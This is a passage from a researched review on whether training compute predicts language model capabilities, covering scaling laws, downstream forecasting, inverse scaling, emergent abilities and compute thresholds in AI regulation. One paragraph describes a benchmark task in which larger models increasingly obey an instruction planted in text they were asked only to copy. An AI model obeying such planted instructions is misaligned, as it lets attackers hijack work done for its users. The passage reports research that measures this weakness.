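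Developers train small models this far past the Chinchilla optimum on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. At 10^23 FLOP, the rule recommends a model with about 29 billion parameters. A model with one billion parameters needs about a twenty-ninth of the operations per token, and if many people use it, that saving can easily outweigh the inefficiency of its training. According to Czech and colleagues, developers still frequently train the largest models close to the optimum.

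This weakens the link between compute and loss at the lower threshold. For 10^23 FLOP, the corrected formula gives a loss of 2.03 for a model with 29 billion parameters and 2.20 for a model with one billion. A run that split its compute well between parameters and data could reach 2.20 with about 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 27 times less. The exact factor is uncertain because none of the runs behind the formula used more than 500 billion tokens. Still, two models just above the Commission's threshold could clearly differ a great deal in quality.

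The European Commission allows for some of this by making the criterion only indicative. A model that just transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually capable across a wide range of tasks.

### Did Chinchilla cause the change?

Chinchilla played only a small part in the reasons that regulators and their advisers gave for switching from parameters to operations. Heim and Koessler cite the paper as one of several that link compute to loss, but they argue for basing rules on compute rather than parameters mostly on other grounds. A mixture-of-experts design can greatly increase the number of parameters without making a model more capable. Developers can also get under a parameter limit by pruning a finished model, which removes parameters that contribute little and keeps most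 of the model's abilities. And compute already reflects the number of parameters.

One of their arguments does depend on compute-optimal training. They expect developers to choose the best ratio of parameters to data. If developers do, a regulator can estimate a model's size from its training compute. This works fairly well near 10^25 FLOP but fails for the small models around 10^23, where the Commission's own examples range from 870 to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

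The European Commission gave a more practical reason. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in a single figure that developers can estimate fairly easily, so one threshold can cover both. The Commission called compute an imperfect proxy and said it might change its approach later. It cited Kaplan and colleagues for the formula C ≈ 6PD, and their 2020 experiments had already shown that loss depends on both model size and data.

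Chinchilla probably mattered more through its effect on developers. While they all trained on about 300 billion tokens, a limit on parameters also limited compute, so a regulator could have used either. Once developers began to vary the amount of training text widely, a rule based on parameters alone would have missed small models with very long training runs.

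## Does a lower loss tell us what a model can do?

The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 1 or 2% lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla's average score on MMLU was 7.6 percentage points higher, although it did worse than Gopher in a few subjects. A small improvement in loss can therefore accompany a large improvement in a benchmark's average score and lower scores in some of its subjects.

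Someone who uses compute as a proxy for capability might be claiming that average performance across many tasks rises with compute, that researchers can forecast performance on a specific task, or that they can forecast a dangerous skill. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. It also depends on whether researchers compare models that share data and methods, as most of the careful experiments do, or models from different developers, which a legal threshold has to cover.

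### Forecasting an average

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three large text collections called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb, and between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter, so many of the models were well past the Chinchilla optimum. They then averaged each model's error rate over 17 tasks, which included common-sense questions, reading comprehension and school science. The average followed a simple curve:

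Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Err is the average share of questions a model gets wrong and L is its loss. The other three letters are fitted constants, and ε is the error rate that a model with a very high loss would have. Under this formula, each equal step down in loss removes more errors than the step before. Each step also takes more compute than the last, so the two effects partly offset each other.

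To test the method, Gadre and colleagues fitted their formulas to six small models and predicted the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. The table shows how far off each prediction was, as a percentage of the model's actual error rate.

| Training text | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | Average of 17 tasks |
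|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The forecasts for single tasks miss by a lot. If a model actually got 40% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a relative error of 82% would put the forecast off by about 33 percentage points. The forecasts for the average across tasks were within 3% every time, presumably because the irregularities of single tasks largely cancel out.

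The 0.05% error was probably partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the six small models out of the fit, the prediction error on RedPajama rose to 10.6%. For a smaller model trained on far more text per parameter, the error was 3.6%. A few percent seems a fairer estimate of the method's error when the small models used in the fit are large enough.

The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by ten points. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, and they report that adding harder tasks such as MMLU doesn't invalidate the result. But the main average leaves out tasks that small models can't do. Training the largest model in the test took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, and the European threshold is about 1,750 times higher.

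### One task at a time

Gadre and colleagues took their 17 tasks from a set of 46. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) sorted all 46 by how the score changed as the loss fell. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, the scores were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

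Whether a task looks predictable depends partly on which models are tested, so the 61% figure is not the share of all tasks that are inherently unpredictable. The models were small, and a task will show no trend if none of the models can do it. The range of losses matters too. In another group's experiments, Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because the models' losses were too close together. The trend was visible across the wider range of losses that Gadre and colleagues had covered. On CommonsenseQA, the other group's models improved smoothly, while those of Gadre and colleagues alternately improved and worsened. One known difference is that Gadre and colleagues gave the models fewer answers to choose from.

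The relation between loss and ability can even depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models did better at a given loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on computer code. So two models with the same loss on one kind of text can differ both in ability and in their loss on other text.

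Forecasts for single tasks do work under favourable conditions. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted the scores of two models from the OLMo 2 series, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice tests. They trained 16 much smaller models with the same design on the same mixture of text, using less than 1% of the compute of the two targets. Then they worked in two steps:

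1. They predicted the loss on the correct answers to a test from the number of parameters and training tokens, with a formula of the same form as Chinchilla's.
2. They predicted the share of correct answers from that loss, with an S-shaped curve that starts near chance and levels off towards 100%.

The forecasts for both targets were within 2 points on four tests, including MMLU, and about 4 points off on average across all eight. When Bhagia and colleagues skipped the intermediate step and predicted the scores directly from parameters and tokens, the average error was more than 30 points. They also tried using total compute in the first step, but the formula then fitted the small models less well on every test, because a FLOP count doesn't show how compute is split between parameters and tokens.

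Asking a model to name the letter of the right option doesn't work until it has several billion parameters, so they counted the answer text to which the model gave the highest probability as its choice. They also dropped two tests as too noisy. Among the tests they examined, forecasts tended to be worse where a small model's loss fluctuated more near the end of its training. The correlation between this fluctuation and the forecast error was 0.82, so a small training run can give some warning of a poor forecast.

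Training the larger of the two target models took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a little more than GPT-3 and about a twenty-fifth of the European threshold. The result is good evidence that a developer can forecast some ordinary test scores for its own next model. The method is much less useful to an outsider, because it requires the developer's training text and a new series of small models.

### The probability of wrong answers

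Part of the difficulty comes from how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed this calculation step by step for five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score tracked training compute across the models in a family.

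The logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer is the loss on that answer with the sign changed. On ARC-Challenge, a difficult school science test, this score had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. Dividing the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the listed options reduced that share to 40%. Marking each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

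In an invented example, a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and each of three wrong answers 0.20. It gets the question right because it picks the most probable answer. A larger model gives the right answer 0.45 but one of the wrong answers 0.50. Its loss on the right answer is 0.80, lower than the small model's 0.92, but it gets the question wrong.

More compute tends to raise the probability of the wrong options along with the right one. For instance, a model that has learned that the answer must be a planet may give more probability to every planet on the list. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. These effects don't simply cancel over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close to overtaking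 the right one.

Scaling laws for loss describe only the probability a model gives to the text that actually came next. They leave out the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers on a multiple-choice test, which also affect its score. Schaeffer and colleagues thought researchers might be able to fit separate trends for the wrong answers, but they had not shown that the trends would extrapolate. The models they studied had at most 13 billion parameters.

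### Tasks on which larger models do worse

On some tasks the score falls as compute rises, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest that offered cash prizes for examples. The organizers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Of 99 entries, 11 won a prize.

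In one winning task, the model has to complete a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish with "fonder", because they had learned the saying better. Another task adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions. Small models scored about as well as chance, while larger ones could answer the original questions but answered as if the "not" were missing, so they scored below chance. In a third, the model has to judge whether a simple logical argument is valid. Small models answered yes nearly every time and large ones almost never did. Every argument in the set was valid, so a small model could have got full marks by always answering yes.

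In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues ran the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, the score fell and then rose as the models got larger, and on one it rose throughout. Wei and colleagues suggested that medium-sized models solve an easier task that resembles the real one, and that the largest models learn to ignore it. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the remaining four trends flat or U-shaped.

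The recoveries were often partial. On several tasks the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues also obtained results for OpenAI's later GPT-4 on five of the tasks. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the logical arguments but did worse than chance on the altered quotations.

The task most relevant to safety is called Prompt Injection. The model has to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any instructions inside them, and one sentence contains the kind of instruction an attacker might plant. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, as models learned to do the copying, and then got worse as they started to obey the planted instruction. Following instructions is a useful general skill, but here it made the models easier to attack. This was one of the four tasks on which PaLM didn't reverse the decline.

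The contest can't show how common inverse scaling is, because the entrants were looking for it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea. On 115 of 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion. The small models averaged 66% on those problems and the large models 42%. Some of that gap comes from selection, since the 115 are the problems on which the small models did better, and the comparison uses parameters, not compute. Average performance can still rise when inverse scaling is this common, but a forecaster can't assume that performance on a particular task will improve.

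### Comparing models from different developers

A legal threshold ranks models from many developers by their compute. Owen (2024) fitted curves of this kind to the benchmark scores of public models from several families. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Owen found an S-shaped curve best described the relation between scale and score. The weakness of this approach is that it treats one developer's computing operations as equal to another's.

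*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others. A single underlying dimension, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three dimensions accounted for about 97%.

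Within a family, a model's position S on this general dimension rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute C:

S = θ × log C + ν

Compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family that Ruan and colleagues checked. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the 77 models are spread over 21 families, an average of fewer than four each, and a straight line often fits three or four points well. The slope θ and the starting level ν differ from family to family, so two models with the same compute can have quite different general scores.

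Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would score on four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that the ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. Predictions from a model's position on the three dimensions were accurate, while those from training compute were much worse, which they thought was probably because compute isn't comparable across model families. Their published formulas also gave accurate predictions for models released in the following months, including Llama 3.1 405B.

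Ruan and colleagues used the same method to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, from the results of weaker models. The prediction relied on GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so GPT-4 had to exist first. They didn't know GPT-4's training compute, and the method didn't require it. They showed that some complex abilities can be predicted from simpler ones, but not that they can be predicted from compute.

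Competing developers train on different data, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the families. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) in which models with the same loss had the same capabilities as long as they were trained on the same data, even if they differed in size, design, training settings or tokenizer.

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis of models from many developers, compares compute and ability more directly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored at or below the level of random guessing. Above that, scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, scores rose by 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

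At 12 points per factor of ten, a model trained with 10% more than 10^25 FLOP would score about one point higher than a model trained with 10% less. If better data and methods added 6 points, a developer could match a rival that used about three times as much compute. Denain found such differences, with newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperforming older ones trained with the same amount of compute.

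This also makes the slope of 12 points hard to interpret. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the rise that appears to come from compute may come from methods. Denain had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. Models like o1 work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, these reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Leaving them out probably makes compute look like a better guide to the strongest models than it is.

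To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI says, without giving figures, that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. It reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. Epoch AI warns that comparing models from very different years raises such correlations, since a 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any benchmark. A strong correlation between compute and capability over six years therefore doesn't show that compute can rank models from the same year.

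### Dangerous skills and the needs of a threshold

None of these forecasting studies tried to predict a dangerous skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The methods that work for ordinary tests would be hard to apply to such skills, because they need small models that already show some of the skill, scores that change smoothly, and training data that stays the same. Every small model may score zero on a long and difficult harmful task, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. The score also depends on how the tester asks. PaLM's score, for example, changed when the prompt included one solved example.

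Checking a forecast would also require a reliable measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that people often discover unexpected capabilities after a system is in use. If a test doesn't find a dangerous skill, the model may lack that skill, or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

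Heim and Koessler use a compute threshold only as an initial filter, which doesn't require such a forecast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) adopts their argument. *Beyond Training* (2026) also accepts using compute to pre-screen models, though it cites a critic who considers the relationship between compute and risk "neither stable nor monotonic". Inverse scaling supports the critic on some individual tasks, but an initial filter doesn't need to predict performance on any particular task.

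A compute filter needs average performance to rise with compute across developers. The evidence for this is strong among models that share data and methods, and moderate across developers. Performance at a given level of compute varies enough between developers that a model trained with a few times less compute than the threshold may be as capable as one above it. The filter therefore separates models a hundredfold apart in compute much better than models a factor of two apart.

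It also depends on dangerous skills occurring mostly in models with high average performance, and the evidence for that is indirect. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and in tests by Ruan and colleagues, programming skill was an important predictor of how well a model performed as an agent. But a benchmark's correlation with Epoch AI's index can be as low as 0.46, even though the index includes that benchmark. A developer could also train a smaller model specifically for biology or hacking, and its average score might give little warning of that skill. A law that treated crossing the threshold as proof of a particular dangerous skill would depend on compute predicting specific skills, for which there is almost no evidence.

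## Do new abilities appear unpredictably as models grow?

If every small model fails a task completely, a forecaster has no trend to extend to larger ones. In 2022 Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected dozens of tasks on which small models failed and larger ones succeeded. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defines an emergent ability as one that "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays at the level of random guessing and then rises steeply.

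### Where scores left chance

The evidence came from several model families, including GPT-3, PaLM, Gopher, Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA. In most of the tests, the model got a few solved examples in its prompt and no further training. One test was adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero as compute grew by several factors of ten, until the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. LaMDA didn't improve until about 10^23 FLOP.

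Another test, Word in Context, is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models and a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored no better than chance, but the PaLM model with 540 billion parameters scored above it.

| Ability | First model to show it | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefiting from written-out steps in 8-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
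| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Benefiting from written-out steps in maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These examples span a factor of about 28,000 in compute, so they aren't evidence of a single amount at which new abilities appear. The amount needed for a given ability also varies between models. Wei, Tay and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which had more parameters and training compute, did not. They suggest that better data and differences in design may explain this.

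### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of n tokens and gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^n. For a ten-token answer, that gives:

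| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three wrong tokens on average but adds only 11 points to the score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes half as many wrong tokens but adds 49 points. A small test set exaggerates the contrast, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions, the same as a model that can't do the task at all.

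Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. For instance, a model that hasn't learned to carry digits will tend to get several digits wrong together. The researchers use the formula to explain the shape of the curve, which doesn't require it to be exact.

The formula also doesn't predict when the rise will come. Between the first and last rows of the table, the loss on the answer falls by a factor of about 13. Under the 2020 scaling law, lowering the average loss on ordinary text that much would take more than 10^22 times the compute. Loss on arithmetic answers must therefore fall far faster than average loss, so a forecaster needs to measure it separately.

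### Re-scoring old models and making jumps in new ones

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only completely correct answers, the score on longer answers jumped at the largest model. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer. By that measure, the models improved steadily with size. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest model got some answers completely right.

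Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published results from BIG-bench, the source of many of the claimed examples. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other marking a multiple-choice answer right or wrong. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks use those rules. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. In a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's results on multiple-choice tasks using the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

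Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in newly trained image networks. Some networks compressed small photographs and rebuilt them, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the score rose abruptly. They got a similar result by requiring several correct answers in a row from networks that recognise handwritten characters. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but not that this happened with any particular language task.

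In a press article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his colleagues make a narrower claim in the paper, where they write that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages and explicitly don't rule out real ones. They couldn't run PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they couldn't re-score Word in Context.

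Wei, Tay and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell as small models grew, even though their scores stayed flat. But they pointed out that this didn't show at what scale the scores would rise, and that some jumps occurred on tasks without long answers, where partial credit isn't an issue.

### When only the whole answer counts

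One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A program that almost works may be useless, and someone who asks for a sum wants the right total. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) objected that substituting a smoother score doesn't explain the sudden rise in the score evaluators want to know. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made the same point about policy decisions, where the quantity of interest may itself be pass or fail.

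Both sides agree that the exact-match score in the ten-token example rises sharply, but they disagree about how much this matters. If a model's practical usefulness really does go from almost nothing to 60% over a small range of compute, its users will experience a sudden change even though the underlying probabilities moved gradually.

Snell and colleagues add that a suitable smooth measure can be hard to find. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, they scored models by the probability they gave the correct answer instead of by whether they answered correctly, and scores still jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues could choose a measure after seeing models that could already do the task. Someone with only small models to study has to choose before knowing which measure will track later success.

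*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) takes the objection further, arguing that researchers cannot tell from any score whether a new ability has appeared and must examine what changed inside the network. As models grow, they may acquire several abilities abruptly, each at a slightly different size, while their average loss falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues discussed a similar hypothesis, that language modelling consists of many small separate skills and larger networks learn more of them. They thought it deserved more study.

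### Abilities tied to a level of loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against loss instead of model size or compute. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. Models of different sizes followed the same curve.

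Du and colleagues still found the turning point on the exam questions when they used continuous measures, including the Brier score. A model that spreads probability evenly over four options gets a Brier score of 0.75, and lower scores are better. A model that confidently picks options at random scores worse, so it can improve simply by becoming less confident. The Brier score fell among the weaker models, but it didn't get below 0.75 until the loss reached the turning point. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement might also have come from becoming less confident, although the models and tasks were different.

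An ability that depends on a model's loss could appear at very different amounts of compute, because the compute needed to reach a given loss depends on the balance between model size and training data. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with a billion parameters trained with 10^23 FLOP uses about 27 times as much compute as a well-balanced run with the same loss.

The turning point applies only to models trained on the same data. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes two models with the same average loss but very different abilities on test material that differed from the training text. Du and colleagues also caution that reducing the loss further may not produce more turning points.

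### Chance differences between training runs

Most graphs of emergence show one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of each size many times with different random seeds, which set the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In one experiment they trained 200 small Transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

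As the models grew, the share of runs in the successful group rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a smooth curve or an abrupt jump, depending on which group each run fell into. The two groups stayed separate when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. So the difference between having the ability and lacking it was real for a single model, but the probability of acquiring it changed smoothly with size. No run succeeded below a certain minimum size, which was well below the size at which most runs did.

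Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, randomised part of each model's last layers 80 times, and retrained it on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up a tenth of the text, the models with half a billion parameters scored either near 0% or at least 25%, while those with 1.5 billion all scored around 25% or better. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the models near 0% were failing to give valid answers. In this experiment, much of the jump came from learning the answer format rather than from a sudden gain in knowledge.

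Other evidence for abrupt change also comes from small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. None of this shows how often such changes occur in models near the legal thresholds. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, still describes it as contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

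### Forecasting a jump

Hu and colleagues looked for a trend among small models that seemed to fail completely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same problem until it succeeds once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on the 50,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 1 in 50,000. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of this order, and the rates rose steadily with model size.

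They fitted the success rate with the formula

S = e^(−cP^(−α))

where P is the number of parameters and c and α are fitted constants. From smaller models they predicted how often a model with 2.4 billion parameters would write correct programs, and the forecast was off by only 0.05%. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used, training that model took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. On some other tasks success grew faster than the formula allowed, so a forecast based on it would have come out too low. The method also requires a task that nobody can pass by guessing, which rules out multiple-choice tests.

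Snell and colleagues studied tasks where small models score no better than chance. When they fine-tuned models on examples of a task, scores started to rise at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models, and more examples moved that point to a still higher loss. They measured this shift for different numbers of examples, then extended the trend back to the handful in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

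On four benchmarks, the estimates were within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. Under the 2020 scaling law, an error of 0.1 at a loss of around 2 corresponds to a nearly threefold difference in compute. In the best cases, the method gave an accurate forecast from models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. At the rate Epoch AI estimated training runs were growing, that is little more than a year's warning.

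Ruan and colleagues also successfully forecast performance on four tasks that others had called emergent, using scores on ordinary benchmarks. Each of the three approaches uses information missing from the flat score: very rare successes, the response to fine-tuning, or performance on related tests.

### Sudden, unpredicted and unpredictable

People debating emergent abilities often conflate three claims. An ability is sudden if performance rises steeply over a small range of scale. It is unpredicted if nobody forecast it, and unpredictable if nobody could have forecast it from the information available beforehand. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) found that "emergent" is also used for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train, whether or not it is sudden or surprising.

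The evidence that abilities appear suddenly is good when scoring is all or nothing, and mixed otherwise. Some jumps disappear under a continuous measure, while others remain as a turning point or as a split between successful and failed runs. Gaps in compute between models also make improvement look more sudden. PaLM's largest version used almost nine times as much compute as the next largest, so its score on Word in Context could have risen gradually between the two.

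The Word in Context test also provides a clear case of an unpredicted ability. When GPT-3 failed the test, its developers suspected its design, in which the model predicts each token only from those before it. They proposed training a model of similar size that could use the text on both sides. PaLM later succeeded with essentially the same one-directional design and more compute, which showed that experts with access to the best model of its time had misjudged what more scale would do.

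An ability that appears suddenly may still have been predictable. Wei, Tay and colleagues reasoned that nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating the performance of small models, because small models lack it. That is true of the score, which is flat in small models, but the forecasts by Hu and Snell and their colleagues show that other measurements of the same models can contain a trend. Schaeffer and colleagues called the improvement "predictable" after re-scoring existing models, but they didn't forecast a larger model's score before it was trained.

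There is much better evidence that new abilities often go unpredicted than that they are unpredictable in principle. For a known task with plenty of examples, researchers can sometimes forecast a jump in performance over a modest increase in compute. But if success varies between otherwise identical training runs, as Zhao and colleagues found, even a perfect forecasting method could give only the probability that a developer's single large model will succeed.

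No comparable method exists for an ability that nobody has thought to test. Wei, Tay and colleagues noted that researchers probably don't know the full range of tasks a language model can perform from a prompt. They listed as candidates for future emergence dozens of BIG-bench tasks that even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models couldn't do. A developer could try Snell and colleagues' method on each of those tasks, but it wouldn't predict a dangerous skill missing from the list. That possibility later made emergence an argument for cautious thresholds.

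## How did governance papers cite the scaling laws?

Most studies that tested whether compute predicts capability appeared in 2024 or later, but the proposal to regulate by compute is older. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, OpenAI and Microsoft suggested compute thresholds in policy documents of May 2023. Longer papers then argued for thresholds using the evidence available, mainly the 2020 loss curves, the Chinchilla results and some benchmark scores. Some of these papers cite the scaling laws to show that loss falls as compute grows, and others cite them to show that capability rises.

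### The 2023 white paper

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, proposed rules for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Such rules have to identify these models before anyone trains them, and Appendix A describes several ways to do so without recommending one. The simplest is to cover every foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP.

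The appendix justifies this option in two sentences. It states that compute "empirically correlates with breadth and depth of capabilities in foundation models" and refers to Appendix B for the demonstration. From this it infers that there is good reason to think compute also correlates with the likelihood of dangerous capabilities.

Appendix B doesn't demonstrate the correlation. One of its two charts shows the compute used to train notable AI systems over the years, and the other reproduces the loss curves of Kaplan and colleagues, with a note that Hoffmann and colleagues had since updated them. Neither chart shows what a model can do. Only one sentence in the appendix addresses that, stating that more compute has reliably improved performance on many of the tasks models are trained for and on many similar downstream tasks. It cites only a January 2023 literature review by Pablo Villalobos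 of Epoch AI.

Appendix B also limits the claim. Anderljung and colleagues write that a scaling law can reliably predict a model's loss, but that loss is currently an "unreliable predictor of downstream performance on individual tasks", citing inverse scaling and sudden gains in ability as examples. This doesn't contradict Appendix A, because models can improve on average while performance on individual tasks remains hard to forecast, as Gadre and colleagues later found. But the data in Appendix B measure loss rather than the average task performance on which Appendix A's argument depends.

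The white paper did contain better evidence. Its main text includes a chart of task scores from Wei, Tay and colleagues, in which models gain abilities as training compute grows, but Anderljung and colleagues use it only to show that abilities can appear suddenly. In a footnote, they add that Gopher, Chinchilla and GPT-4 all did better on MMLU than forecasters had expected. This is stronger evidence that progress was rapid than that compute caused it, since Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same amount of training compute.

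Another claim in Appendix B supports a compute threshold better than the loss curve does. Anderljung and colleagues expect the most capable models to keep using very large amounts of compute, even if growth in compute slows, because they think the best methods will be those that can use it. They take this idea from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. If they are right, a threshold can identify the most capable models even though compute ranks the others badly. The chart of compute over time is consistent with this expectation but can't test it, because the chart doesn't show how capable each model was.

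### Where the number came from

The 10^26 FLOP figure reflects the size and price of the largest training runs in 2023, rather than a particular point on the loss curve. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues say this was perhaps more compute than any developer had used by then, citing estimates from Our World in Data, a statistics website. In another footnote, they put the cost of that much compute at nearly $100 million or more.

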